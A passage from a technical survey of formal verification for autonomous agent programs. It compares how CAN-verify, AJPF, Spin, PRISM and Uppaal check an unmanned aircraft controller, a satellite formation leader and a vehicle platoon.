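All these routes leave some choices to an implementation. *CAN-verify*, by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, instead starts from a formal definition of its language, the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN). CAN extends AgentSpeak with tasks that run side by side, recovery from failed plans and goals that the agent pursues until a stated condition is true. Its definition usually allows an agent to choose any applicable plan, not just the first.

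CAN-verify represents the agent's state as a bigraph, a mathematical structure that describes a system as graphs. It represents the rules of the language as operations that rewrite part of the bigraph. The program BigraphER applies these rules in every possible way to produce a graph of all reachable states, and PRISM checks the requirements on that graph of states. Four requirements are built in: that a task succeeds on every run, succeeds on some run, fails on every run or fails on some run. Users can add others in English sentences with fixed wording, which the tool translates into CTL.

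In one example, an unmanned aircraft surveys an area after a volcanic eruption. It analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time, and both tasks need working memory and storage. Each plan's guard requires both resources to be free. CAN-verify reported that the survey does not always succeed, and Xu and colleagues suspected a race between the tasks. The program's action descriptions allow this run:

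| Step | Dust task | Photo task | Memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan begins | Plan begins | Free | Free |
| 2 | Collects dust | | In use | Free |
| 3 | | Saves photographs | In use | In use |
| 4 | Cannot send results without free storage | Cannot compress photographs without free memory | In use | In use |

Each task holds the resource the other needs. Checking the guards at the start of each plan was not enough, because the resources could become unavailable before the plan used them. When Xu and colleagues made the aircraft finish the dust task before starting the photographs, the survey succeeded on every run.

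Working from a formal definition does not prevent state explosion. In another example, a robot cleans and inspects every floor of a building. As the number of floors rose to 20, the time to build the graph grew exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. Xu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a tool that developers use while designing an agent.

A CAN-verify result is further from a deployed robot than an AJPF result. CAN-verify can run a program, but it only records what the actions should do and cannot perform them, so a working robot needs another implementation. Each action also has only one declared effect. In the examples, "vacuum" always leaves the floor clean, whereas the cleaning robot in the opening example could run low on battery with the floor still dirty. The developer has to trust the translation into bigraphs, the encoded rules and the translation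 of the English requirements. A mistake in an encoded rule could affect every CAN program, but because the rules are reused, researchers have more chances to find it than they would in a model written for one agent.

### Which interpreters a result covers

Xu and colleagues argue that checking an implementation may reveal little about how the language is meant to work. Their example is Gwendolen, whose implementation selects only the first applicable plan. Although its output runs on Spin, the early Promela translation of AgentSpeak also selects only the first applicable plan by default.

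This limitation can hide the cleaning robot's missing guard. If the programmer lists the recharge plan first, a check that takes only the first applicable plan proves G ¬stranded, while a check that allows any applicable plan finds a run that strands the robot. That run is a false alarm for a developer whose interpreter will always take the first plan, but it becomes a real error if someone moves the agent to another interpreter or reorders the plans.

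A proof about every run that a language's definition allows covers every interpreter that follows the definition, because such an interpreter can produce only those runs. The proof still depends on the model of the environment, and it doesn't cover an interpreter with a bug. If a robot's interpreter wrongly evaluated "not Belief(low)" as true, CAN-verify would not detect the problem, because it doesn't run that interpreter. AJPF or a checker like the one for GOAL could detect it if the robot uses the same interpreter as the checker.

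Results about some run carry over less reliably to the deployed agent, even when the interpreter is correct. CAN-verify can confirm that a task succeeds on at least one run, and vGOAL's tool can confirm that the robots have at least one way to finish, but the deployed interpreter may never choose that run. Suppose an agent has two applicable plans and only the second works. The language definition allows a successful run, but an interpreter that always takes the first plan will never produce it.

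## An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air: one task in three checkers

The manufacturer of a crewed aircraft has to show a regulator that the aircraft is safe, but not that its pilot will make good decisions. As Fisher and colleagues point out, safety arguments usually assume that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. When software makes the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer needs evidence about those decisions as well. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, examined whether model checking could supply some of it. They wrote a similar aircraft controller for Spin, PRISM and AJPF, and checked each version against three of the UK's Rules of the Air:

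- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The team picked the first two partly because they can conflict. It left out rules about specific heights and distances because its models contained no such numbers.

### Three versions of the controller

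The Promela version has four processes. The Executive directs the flight, a sensor unit looks for other aircraft, a navigation manager requests heading changes, and air traffic control grants or refuses clearance to taxi. This version has no simulated airspace, so the sensor unit and the navigation manager send alerts at arbitrary moments. When an aircraft approaches, the Executive enters the state EmergencyAvoid and sets its direction to right. Once the danger has passed, it returns to what it was doing.

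The PRISM version has much the same structure, but it was harder to write and debug because PRISM's language lacks message channels and loops. The Gwendolen version has 36 plans that take the aircraft from the ramp to landing. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a conference paper by Webster, Fisher and colleagues from the same year, describes a version with 44 plans, in which only the Executive is a Gwendolen agent and Java code simulates the other three components.

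Checking one rule took milliseconds in Spin and PRISM, but minutes or hours in AJPF. Neither paper gives exact times. These times don't compare the tools alone, because the controllers also differed. The Promela Executive reads messages and sets a few variables, while the Gwendolen Executive maintains beliefs and goals and selects from dozens of plans. Webster and colleagues attribute the slower checks to the added complexity of the agent programs. They published no state counts, so readers can't tell how much of the difference came from larger graphs and how much from slower processing of each state.

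Exact AJPF times appear in a 2014 journal article by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. By then the Executive had grown and communicated with seven subsystems, including a route planner and a fuel sensor. The article gives AJPF's output for one property, before and after the team corrected a mistake in the program:

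| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Error found | No errors |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states | 28 | 365 |
| Bytecode instructions | 563,626,936 | 1,694,244,565 |
| Maximum memory | 107 MB | 70 MB |

The first run was shorter because AJPF stopped at the violation. These times fit the earlier "minutes and hours", but they are for a larger program and a different property, so they can't be compared with the 2011 Spin times. You also can't tell much about the time from the number of states, since AJPF needed only 13 seconds for the earlier aircraft example with 343 states.

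### A sensor that misses one aircraft in twenty

PRISM could also answer a question that the other two checkers could not. In the first models the sensor always worked. The team then gave the PRISM model a sensor that detects an approaching aircraft 95% of the time and leaves the controller in normal flight the other 5%. It asked for the probability of

G (objectIsApproaching → state = EmergencyAvoid)

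and PRISM returned 0.867.

The result is lower than 0.95 because the formula covers a whole run, and one missed aircraft makes it false. If every run had exactly two independent encounters, the probability would be 0.95² = 0.9025, and with three it would be 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. Webster and colleagues describe 0.867 as the share of paths with an approaching aircraft on which the controller turns right. But the formula is also true on runs where no aircraft approaches, so such runs would raise the figure.

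They suggest that such numbers could help with certification, which requires that a single potentially catastrophic failure occur no more than once in 10⁹ flying hours. The model doesn't include how many hours a run represents or how often aircraft meet head-on, and an engineer would need both to compare 0.867 with that limit.

### A planted error and an accidental one

To test the agent version, the team planted a mistake in the plan for handling two alerts at once. If an aircraft is approaching and the navigation manager also wants a new heading, the Executive should deal with the aircraft first. The faulty plan, in simplified notation, adds both goals:

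```
+!decide(objectApproaching, changeHeading) : {B normalFlight}
    <- +!handleObject, +!handleHeading
```

Near an aerodrome, the controller then turns right to avoid the other aircraft and immediately turns left to follow its route, while it still believes that the aircraft is approaching. When the team checked the head-on rule, AJPF reported the violation. This confirmed that AJPF could detect a realistic mistake in this program, but the team already knew about it.

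The error behind the 2014 timings is stronger evidence, because nobody had planted it. The Executive received the fuel level at three points in a mission but deleted the old value at only two of them, so it could hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route that needed more fuel than the aircraft had. AJPF found the error by checking whether the Executive eventually deletes every belief about the fuel level. Flight simulation had missed it because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel.

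The 2011 Promela model had no fuel beliefs, so a model like it could not have contained this error. A modeller could have added fuel beliefs, but to reproduce the error would also have had to leave out the same deletion that was missing from the program.

### Three rules as formulas

Running the real program does not ensure that the formula expresses the rule. The table gives the 2011 formulas with slightly shortened names. For PRISM, the team used almost the same formulas as for Spin but put them inside P≥1 [ … ], which requires them to hold with probability 1.

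| Rule | Spin and PRISM | AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | G (objectIsApproaching → direction = Right) | G (B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)) |
| Near an aerodrome | G ((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching) → ¬(direction = Right)) | G ((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right)) |
| Taxi clearance | G (state = Taxiing → haveClearance) | G (B taxiing → ¬B taxiClearanceGiven) |

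The AJPF formula for taxi clearance contains an extra "not", so it requires the aircraft to taxi only when it does not believe it has clearance. A correct program would violate this formula, and a program that taxied without ever asking for clearance would satisfy it. The "not" is almost certainly a printing mistake, because the conference paper, Fisher and colleagues and the 2014 article all print the formula without it, and the team reported that its agent obeyed the rule. If the team had entered the wrong formula in AJPF, a correct program would have failed the check, which would probably have exposed the mistake.

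A formula that is true for the wrong reason is harder to notice. In the plans printed in the conference paper, the Executive adds the belief objectIsApproaching only after setting its direction to right. Suppose a programmer deleted the plan that does this, and no other plan added the belief. The Executive would ignore the sensor's alert and fly straight on, yet the head-on formula would hold because its condition would never be true. The planted error violated the formula only because the Executive had added the belief before it turned left.

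A developer could start from the sensor's message instead, and require that whenever the Executive receives an alert, the aircraft eventually turns right. That formula would detect the deleted plan but miss the planted error, because the aircraft does turn right before it turns left, so the developer would need both formulas.

The 2014 article uses a formula of the second type:

G (B intruderAircraft → F B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

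The formula no longer mentions the right turn. Webster and colleagues explain that once the Executive enters this phase, the route planner calculates a route that turns the aircraft right. Compliance with the rule therefore depends on a planner that AJPF did not check. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an aircraft that reacted far too late would pass. The article uses the same formula for two other rules, one requiring the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision and the other forbidding flight dangerously close to other aircraft.

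The aerodrome rule also differs between checkers, because only the Spin and PRISM formulas make an exception when another aircraft is approaching. In AJPF, if the Executive believed that it was changing heading near an aerodrome, that nobody had told it otherwise and that an aircraft was approaching, the head-on formula would require a right turn and the aerodrome formula would forbid one. AJPF confirmed both, so the Executive can never hold all these beliefs at a point where AJPF evaluates the formulas. Changing when the Executive deletes the belief changeHeading could make one of the formulas fail, even if the aircraft flew exactly as before.

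Sometimes the rule is too simple. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would increase the risk of a collision. The team extended the Gwendolen agent to turn left in this case, as a sensible pilot would. The improved program violates the original head-on formula, so the team replaced that formula with three, for an aircraft that intends to turn left, one that intends to turn right and one whose intention is unknown. AJPF confirmed all three. The conference paper recommends validating the properties against the required standards of behaviour, as well as validating the model.

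### Evidence for a regulator

A manufacturer may already have a controller written in SPARK Ada, a language for safety-critical software. Webster and colleagues warn that a model of it in Promela, PRISM's language or Gwendolen may be inaccurate, which would make a proof about the model useless as evidence about the controller. One solution is to write the model first and use formal methods to develop the software from it. Another is to deploy the Gwendolen program itself, which already runs on a Java virtual machine. Like a Promela model, a Gwendolen model of existing Ada code may still be inaccurate.

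Even a deployable program needs a model of its surroundings. The simple alerts of 2011 cannot express the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others, because they contain no distances. Webster, Cameron and colleagues therefore gave AJPF an environment with positions, headings and speeds in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (2012). They also reduced the Executive to the plans it needed to avoid another aircraft, so AJPF did not check the complete program.

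AJPF verified that the Executive never believed the separation was below 500 feet, at every sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps. At the longest range, the two aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in AJPF's environment, but within 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator. The team suspected that this was partly because AJPF's aircraft changed heading instantly. When they added the simulator's turning rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the distance fell to 929 feet, and the 500-foot property still held at every range. The environment model still overstated the separation by 109 feet compared with the simulator, which is an error in the unsafe direction.

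A more detailed environment can also reduce what the checker covers. With a simple on-or-off alert, AJPF can explore both possibilities at every point. In the detailed environment, one intruder flies straight towards the aircraft at a constant height. Webster and colleagues note that if a detailed model never produced a head-on approach, AJPF would never examine the Executive's response to one. They suggest checking the program with several environments, from simple alerts to full physical quantities.

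The 2014 article acknowledges that AJPF would also have to undergo tool qualification, a rigorous assessment of the tool itself, before authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could accept its results. Aviation standards do allow formal methods. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) describes draft guidance on using them "for credit" in certifying airborne software, provided they are at least as good as a conventional approach. RTCA, which publishes the standard, issued this guidance as DO-333 in December 2011, and a 2017 FAA circular recognises DO-178C and its supplements as an acceptable way to show compliance.

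This makes formal analysis admissible in principle, but it is not approval of AJPF or any particular proof. The manufacturer would still have to justify the formulas and the assumptions about the environment, and certify the sensors, actuators and flight controls that carry out the Executive's decisions.

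## Exporting the program's own model to Spin and PRISM

Webster and colleagues wrote their aircraft controller three times, once for each checker, and the differences between the versions made the checkers harder to compare. Dennis and colleagues later developed two-stage verification, which lets several checkers work on one program. AJPF runs the agent program along every path as usual, but saves the resulting graph of states to a file instead of evaluating a formula on it. Spin or PRISM then checks properties on the saved graph. The slow step, running the program along every path, happens only once, and nobody has to write a second version of the agent.

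The developers bypassed AJPF's LTL search, which would otherwise skip paths that don't matter to the formula being checked, and added code that prints the graph in the input language of Spin or PRISM. The user still has to list the basic statements of interest in advance, because AJPF labels the states only with those statements.

### A three-state graph in Promela

In the Promela file, each state becomes a named position in the code, each basic statement becomes a true/false variable and each transition becomes a jump. For the cleaning robot's graph of Start, Low and Clean, the published rules give roughly this:

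```
bool brobotdirty;
bool brobotlow;

active proctype JPFModel() {
state0: brobotdirty = true;  brobotlow = false;
        if
        :: goto state1
        :: goto state2
        fi;
state1: brobotdirty = true;  brobotlow = true;
        goto state0;
state2: brobotdirty = false; brobotlow = false;
        goto state2;
}
```

State 0 is Start, state 1 is Low and state 2 is Clean. The "if" block contains two jumps, and Spin explores both. Spin can search the file quickly because it contains no plans, intentions or interpreter data. A state with no successor gets a print command instead of a jump. *SPIN Beginners' Tutorial* (Ruys, 2002) explains that Spin doesn't evaluate such commands during verification, so the command only marks the end of the run.

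These rules can produce a wrong result if followed literally. Promela sets a new true/false variable to false, so before the code reaches state 0, the file describes a robot that does not believe the room is dirty. The property F ¬dirty is then true immediately, and Spin would report that it holds even though the robot can loop between Start and Low forever. Declaring the variable with its correct starting value would solve this.

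The variables also change one at a time. Suppose a robot puts down its package as it arrives, and the file sets "arrived" to true before it sets "holding" to false. Spin's search then includes a state where both are true, which never occurs in the program. Promela can prevent this by grouping the assignments into a single step. The example that Dennis and colleagues print has one belief, which is false throughout, so neither problem can appear there. Their code may well handle both.

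### The earlier export for Brahms

The idea came from work on Brahms, a language for modelling people and machines. In *A Synergistic and Extensible Framework for Multi-Agent System Verification* (2013), Hunter, Raimondi and colleagues ran a Java simulator for Brahms inside JPF, recorded the graph and translated it automatically into input for Spin, NuSMV and PRISM.

The test scenario was home care, with an elderly person, a helper robot, another automated agent and a human carer. JPF explored 7,792 states in 54 seconds, and the recorded graph had 511 nodes and 690 edges. Spin then checked all ten properties in two seconds in total. The whole process took about one minute, compared with five minutes on the same machine for an earlier method that translated Brahms directly into Promela.

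The direct translation was slower because it put the rules of Brahms into the Promela model along with the scenario, so Spin had to work through those rules during its search. The exported file contained only the states the simulator could reach. A separate model in a fast checker's language is therefore not always quicker, especially if it has to reproduce an interpreter.

Hunter and colleagues also reduced the number of branches by replacing the simulator's 99-way random draw for uncertain belief updates with a custom two-way choice point. This reduced branching as symbolic execution would, but without a constraint solver. For activities of variable length, users can choose to explore only the shortest, longest and median durations, but the check can then miss errors that occur only at other durations.

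The graph has far fewer nodes than JPF had states because each node records only beliefs and facts. Merging states that have the same beliefs and facts but differ in what can happen next can cause false alarms. AJPF's export avoids this by keeping a separate node for every state.

A larger Brahms model recreated conditions on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. JPF generated the model's 28,648 states in 2.5 minutes, and Raimondi reports that Spin checked them in less than two seconds. The modelled pilot could always correct the stall in time. This result is about the researchers' model of a pilot and also depends on their version of Brahms. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2013 that both the export and the direct translation rely on re-implementing Brahms in Java.

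### Six properties of a satellite leader

Dennis and colleagues brought the method to AJPF, where it works for any language with an AIL interpreter and for properties about beliefs and goals. They measured its speed on a Gwendolen agent that leads a formation of four satellites. The leader assigns each satellite a position and waits for replies. Each time it acts, any combination of replies may arrive, so AJPF has to explore every combination.

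Property 1 is G ¬B(lead, bad), meaning that the leader never believes something bad has happened. Property 2 adds a condition:

G (B(lead, informed(ag1)) → F B(lead, maintaining_pos(ag1))) → G ¬B(lead, bad)

The condition is that whenever the leader believes it has told satellite 1 its position, it eventually believes the satellite is holding that position. Properties 3, 4 and 5 add the same condition for satellites 2, 3 and 4. Property 6 adds that whenever the leader believes the formation is a square, it eventually believes it has informed satellite 1.

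All six properties end with the same claim, so if property 1 holds, the other five must hold too. Those five stress-test the checkers but provide no further evidence about the agent.

| Property | Basic statements | AJPF alone | AJPF export | Spin | Export plus Spin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11m20s | 11m17s | 4s | 11m21s |
| 2 | 3 | 13m09s | 13m04s | 5s | 13m09s |
| 3 | 5 | 15m27s | 15m30s | 7s | 15m37s |
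| 4 | 7 | 18m19s | 18m18s | 11s | 18m29s |
| 5 | 9 | 22m14s | 21m54s | 16s | 22m10s |
| 6 | 10 | Stack overflow | 22m03s | 24s | 22m27s |

For a single property, exporting made almost no difference to the time. AJPF's own LTL search added at most 20 seconds to the time spent building the graph, so even an instantaneous search in another tool would have saved little. The exception was property 6, where AJPF ran out of stack space while building the automaton for the formula. Spin had no difficulty with it, using a separate tool, LTL3BA, to translate the formula.

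The export time nearly doubled between properties 1 and 5 because AJPF had more basic statements to evaluate. During export it receives only a list of these statements, not the formula, and re-evaluates each one on JPF's slow virtual machine after every step of the agent. Going from one statement to nine added 637 seconds, or about 80 seconds per statement. The tenth added only nine seconds, so the time varies considerably between statements. The extra temporal condition that came with the tenth statement was enough to make AJPF's automaton builder fail, but it barely affected the export time.

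In their 2013 paper, Dennis and colleagues ran the same six properties on a laptop with the same description, and the times were roughly half as long as in the later paper. Property 5 took 9m22s in AJPF and 8m37s with export, so they concluded that exporting was slightly faster. The later paper concludes that it is slightly slower. The differences are too small and inconsistent to support either conclusion.

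### When one export pays for itself

Exporting saves the most time when the graph is reused. Checking properties 1 to 5 separately in AJPF takes 80m29s. The graph exported for property 5 contains every basic statement in the first four properties, so a developer could export it once in 21m54s and run Spin on it five times. If Spin's times stay the same on this graph, those runs add 43 seconds, for a total of 22m37s.

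Spin's times for the first four properties come from graphs with fewer labels, so they might be longer on the reused graph. But even if every run took 16 seconds, like the one for property 5, the total would be only 23m14s. The 2013 times are 36m40s for the separate checks and about 8m53s for one export and five Spin runs. Reuse makes the work about four times faster in both sets of measurements.

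In general, let Aᵢ be the time AJPF needs to check property i by itself, Sᵢ the time the other tool needs, and G the time to export a graph with all the necessary labels. Exporting saves time if

G + S₁ + … + Sₙ < A₁ + … + Aₙ

If every property takes about the same time, this becomes n > G / (A − S), provided A is larger than S. For properties as simple as property 1, A is 680 seconds and S is 4. With the graph for property 5, G is 1,314 seconds, so n must be greater than 1,314 / 676 ≈ 1.9, and exporting saves time when there are two or more properties to check.

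The number of properties checked on one version of the program is n. If the developer changes a plan, the old graph no longer describes the program, and AJPF has to build a new one. It also has to do this if a new property uses a basic statement that the developer left out of the export.

AJPF also stops at the first violation, as it did with the aircraft's fuel error. Exporting the model would have meant exploring the whole program before another tool could check for the error. A developer who still expects to find mistakes is therefore better off checking in AJPF directly, and exporting once the program is stable and has many requirements to meet.

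A developer could also combine all the requirements into one formula and check it in a single AJPF run. But this makes the automaton larger, and AJPF's automaton builder can fail on long formulas, as property 6 shows.

Exporting still requires the slow AJPF run. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes avoiding it by translating a structured English description of the agent and its environment directly into PRISM. The robot can then query the PRISM model while it is running to compare the consequences of its choices. However, the result depends on the translator, as it did in the translation from AgentSpeak to Promela.

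### Adding probabilities for PRISM

To calculate how likely an event is, PRISM needs a Markov chain, a graph in which every transition has a probability and the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. JPF already branched on random choices, but it did not make each branch's probability available for the graph.

Dennis and colleagues added a Java class called Choice, which holds a list of options and their probabilities. In normal execution, the class picks an option at random using these probabilities. Under AJPF, a replacement method creates a branch for each option, and AJPF's listener attaches the option's probability to the transition.

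In the aircraft graph described earlier, state 2 leads to state 3 if the radar works and to state 5 if it doesn't. A collision is perceptible in both. In PRISM's language, with shortened names, this becomes:

```
[] state = 2 -> 0.9 : (state' = 3) & (collision' = true) & (evade' = false)
              + 0.1 : (state' = 5) & (collision' = true) & (evade' = false);
```

The prime marks a value after the step. The state number and all its labels change together, so PRISM has no half-updated states like those in the Promela file. But the published rules again start every statement as false, which would be wrong for any belief the agent holds from the beginning.

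The method works well when every choice has a known probability. The order in which two agents act usually doesn't, but a Markov chain needs a probability for each order. Hunter and colleagues give each of three equally ranked Brahms activities a probability of one third, which suits a simulator that picks among them at random. For a real scheduler, equal probabilities would be a guess. PRISM also accepts Markov decision processes, which don't need probabilities for such choices. It then computes the highest and lowest possible probabilities instead of a single figure.

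The table shows the export times for the three-plan aircraft and four versions of the more elaborate one with an air traffic controller. The columns for AJPF alone are for checks of a similar property without probabilities.

| Aircraft model | States, AJPF alone | Time, AJPF alone | States, export | Time, export | Time, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4 | 1s | 16 | 1s | 1.3s |
| Complex | 33 | 3s | 42 | 3s | 1.3s |
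| Complex 2 | 81 | 4s | 98 | 6s | 1.3s |
| Complex 3 | 167 | 7s | 200 | 10s | 1.3s |
| Complex 4 | 343 | 13s | 408 | 19s | 1.3s |

PRISM's time is constant because, on graphs this small, most of it is start-up. The figures therefore give little indication of how PRISM would perform on a large agent. PRISM's 1.3 seconds also exclude the time AJPF spent building the graph, and Dennis and colleagues say that the two tools' times can't be compared. The table therefore doesn't support Yang and Holvoet's conclusion that PRISM is significantly more efficient than AJPF and Spin, which they draw from these case studies despite criticising them as rather simple.

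For the complex aircraft, PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft always evades a perceptible collision. This matches the radar's accuracy, so it is a useful test of the export but gives the developers no new information. The result was less obvious in an example from Dennis and colleagues' 2013 paper, where a navigation manager could randomly tell the aircraft to land or change heading. The probability of an evasive manoeuvre when a collision was perceptible fell to 30%.

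Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, later used the export on a robot that tries to keep people from falling into a hole. The robot and two simulated humans were on a grid of 25 squares with the hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could divert a human by getting in the way. AJPF verified that the robot always reached its own target, but it could not verify that the humans never fell in. PRISM showed that one human never fell, while the other fell with a probability of 0.71875.

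That difference arose because the robot always moved first to the far corner, which left the hole between it and human 2. A yes-or-no check would show only that a human can fall, while the probabilities show how often each one does.

The figures are exact for the grid model but differ from the results with real robots. In the original experiment with small wheeled robots, the rescuer saved at least one "human" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the grid model, at least one human is always safe, and both are safe in about 28% of runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their crude model of the environment, in which the robot can reach any square in one step.

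Others have used JPF and PRISM together on ordinary Java programs. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) describes a JPF extension with Java versions of sixty randomized algorithms. For these algorithms, PRISM can add probabilities to JPF's yes-or-no results.

### What the export gives up

When AJPF checks F p directly, it can abandon a path as soon as p becomes true. An exported graph will be used to check other properties too, so AJPF must explore every path to the end. For the largest aircraft model, the export run explored 408 states in 19 seconds, while the direct check explored 343 in 13 seconds. The two runs also tracked different basic statements, so the lost pruning may not explain the whole difference. Property-based slicing is also difficult when one graph is used for several properties. Partial order reduction still works, since JPF applies it while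 building the graph.

Certification is a more serious obstacle. A manufacturer that relies on AJPF would have to qualify it, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that adding Spin could mean qualifying each tool separately and then the combination, which would be expensive. The satellite experiment used a longer chain of tools, which included AJPF's graph builder, the translator to Promela, LTL3BA, Spin and the C compiler that turned Spin's output into a program.

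On the other hand, Spin is probably a more reliable checker. Its developers have worked on its LTL search for decades. AJPF's developers tested theirs against well-known pitfalls, but say there is much less assurance that it is correct. A manufacturer could run both on the same graph and compare the answers. Agreement would increase confidence in the two searches, but it would not reveal a mistake in the graph, because both would start from it.

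As far as abstraction is concerned, exporting does not weaken the main argument for AJPF, which Luckcuck and colleagues express as checking the code the agent will run. Dennis and colleagues point out that AJPF's own LTL search already ran on an automatically generated graph, so they argue that moving the graph to another tool has no significant effect on whether the result is correct. The graph still comes from running the real program, and any detail missing from the exported file was also missing from the graph that AJPF would have searched.

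Their reply does not cover errors in the translation. AJPF would find the cleaning robot's endless loop in its own graph, but Spin would miss it if the Promela file gave "dirty" the wrong starting value. If a programmer changes the program and forgets to export it again, Spin will prove properties of the old version. PRISM's results also depend on probabilities that AJPF's own search never used and that a person had to supply.

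Dennis and colleagues suggest that AJPF could instead store its graph and reload it later. This would keep most of the time saved by reuse and leave only one tool to qualify. But AJPF would still have no way to calculate probabilities and would still need a better automaton builder to handle property 6.

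## A vehicle platoon: agent code and timing checked by different tools

The graph that AJPF exports contains no clocks. Spin can use it to show that one vehicle eventually makes room for another, but not that it does so within 15 seconds. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues needed both kinds of result for a convoy of road vehicles, so they checked the agent's program with AJPF and the convoy's timing with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks.

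### Joining a platoon

A professional driver steers the first vehicle of a platoon, and the others follow automatically, about five metres apart. In each vehicle, a Gwendolen agent decides when to join, leave or change the spacing. Conventional control software handles speed and steering, and another agent converts its measurements into beliefs.

A vehicle that wants to join in front of vehicle X sends a request to the leader, which tells X to fall back. Once X has opened a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends the newcomer an agreement, and the newcomer's driver changes lane by hand. The newcomer's agent then switches on automatic speed control, and adds automatic steering once the vehicle is within 20 metres of the one ahead. Finally, the leader tells X to close the gap.

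The main danger is that the newcomer will change lanes before the gap exists. To prevent this, the newcomer must wait for the leader's agreement, and the leader must not send it until X has made room. AJPF can check whether the newcomer's agent waits, but the order of events across several vehicles, and the time they take, are properties of the whole platoon.

### One property for each tool

For a newcomer called f3, the property is, in simplified notation:

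G (Goal(f3, join) → (¬A(f3, change lane) W B(f3, agreement)))

The operator W means "unless", so f3 does not start to change lane unless it first believes it has the leader's agreement. Kamali and colleagues also give a simpler version, which covers only runs where the agreement never arrives. A vehicle that changed lane shortly before it received the agreement would satisfy the simpler version but violate the full one.

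Uppaal checks timed automata, which are graphs of states with clocks that advance together. A transition can require a clock to be within a range. Kamali and colleagues wrote such a model by hand for a leader and three other vehicles. In the model, a lane change takes 20 ± 5 seconds, and adjusting the spacing or approaching the vehicle ahead takes 10 ± 5 seconds.

| | Agent's decisions | Timing |
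|---|---|---|
| Tool | AJPF | Uppaal |
| Input | The program of one vehicle's agent | A hand-written model of the leader and three vehicles |
| Example | A vehicle never changes lane before it has the leader's agreement | A vehicle that completes joining has taken between 50 and 90 seconds |
| Time | About 12 hours | Under 3 seconds |

They published no state counts for either check, and the inputs are so different that the times don't compare the tools.

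The limits of 50 and 90 seconds do not match the durations given for the model. Joining consists of opening the gap, changing lane, approaching the vehicle ahead and closing the gap, which together should take 30 to 70 seconds. The limits would fit if a lane change took 20 to 30 seconds and each of the other steps took 10 to 20. The limits for leaving the platoon differ from the durations in the same way. The paper's durations or its limits therefore seem to differ from those in the model. Uppaal can work out the consequences of such numbers in seconds, but people have to supply the correct numbers.

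Neither tool could check everything on its own. AJPF has no clocks, and it explores every combination of beliefs and messages, so checking several vehicles was infeasible. Uppaal can handle several vehicles, but its model leaves out the agents' beliefs and plans. Kamali and colleagues also wanted evidence about the actual agent program for certification. They could not run everything as code because they lacked detailed implementations of the communication protocol and vehicle controls.

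### Combining the results

For two vehicles, call the agent programs A₁ and A₂, the vehicles with their surroundings V₁ and V₂, and the communication between them C. The symbol ‖ means "running alongside", so the full system is V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ C ‖ A₂ ‖ V₂. A prime marks a simplified version: V′ and C′ have no time limits, and A′ describes only an agent's inputs and outputs. The argument requires three checks:

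1. V₁′ ‖ A₁ ‖ C′ has the agent properties.
2. V₂′ ‖ A₂ ‖ C′ has the agent properties.
3. V₁ ‖ A₁′ ‖ C ‖ A₂′ ‖ V₂ has the timing properties.

If all three succeed, the full system has both sets of properties. Removing a time limit turns "the message arrives within three seconds" into "the message eventually arrives". The simplified vehicles and communication therefore allow every run of the originals, so anything proved about all their runs also holds for the originals. Each agent property concerns the beliefs, goals and actions of a single agent, so the results for separate agents can be combined. Kamali and colleagues argue that the timing results also hold for the full system, because the agent programs contain no clocks and replacing A with A′ leaves the timing unchanged.

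The argument doesn't cover formulas that mix time and belief, such as "within five seconds, the agent believes it has finished". It also assumes that the agents' computation takes no significant time.

The weakest assumption is that A′ matches the program. Besides A having no clocks, A′ must allow every sequence of messages and commands that A can produce. Suppose the program repeats its request when the leader doesn't answer, but the hand-written automaton sends only one request. Uppaal would then not check how the leader handles the repeat. To reduce this risk, Kamali and colleagues derived formulas from the automaton and checked them on the agent code with AJPF. This detects any behaviour that contradicts one of the formulas, but the formulas may not cover everything the program does. They planned to generate the automaton from AJPF's graph rather than write it by hand.

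The leader's program matters just as much. All the AJPF properties printed in the paper concern a follower, while the rule that the leader waits for the gap appears among the Uppaal results. If the leader's program sent its agreement too early but its automaton waited for the gap, both printed results would still be true, yet the follower would obey its own rule and change lane with no room.

Kamali and colleagues emphasise that the program they checked also controls the vehicles in their simulator and the real vehicle they were developing. However, it has no procedures for keeping the platoon safe during a short communication delay or dissolving it after a long one. A platoon on a public road would need these procedures, but adding them enlarged the state space so much that AJPF could not verify any property.

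### Arbitrary percepts in place of sensors and physics

Every program check needs a model of the environment, and Dennis and colleagues recommend in *Practical Verification* that this model make as few assumptions as possible. They list the percepts the agent's program can receive. Each time the agent acts, the environment model gives it a random subset of these percepts, and AJPF explores every possible subset. The model contains no sensors or physics, so it can include situations that would never occur.

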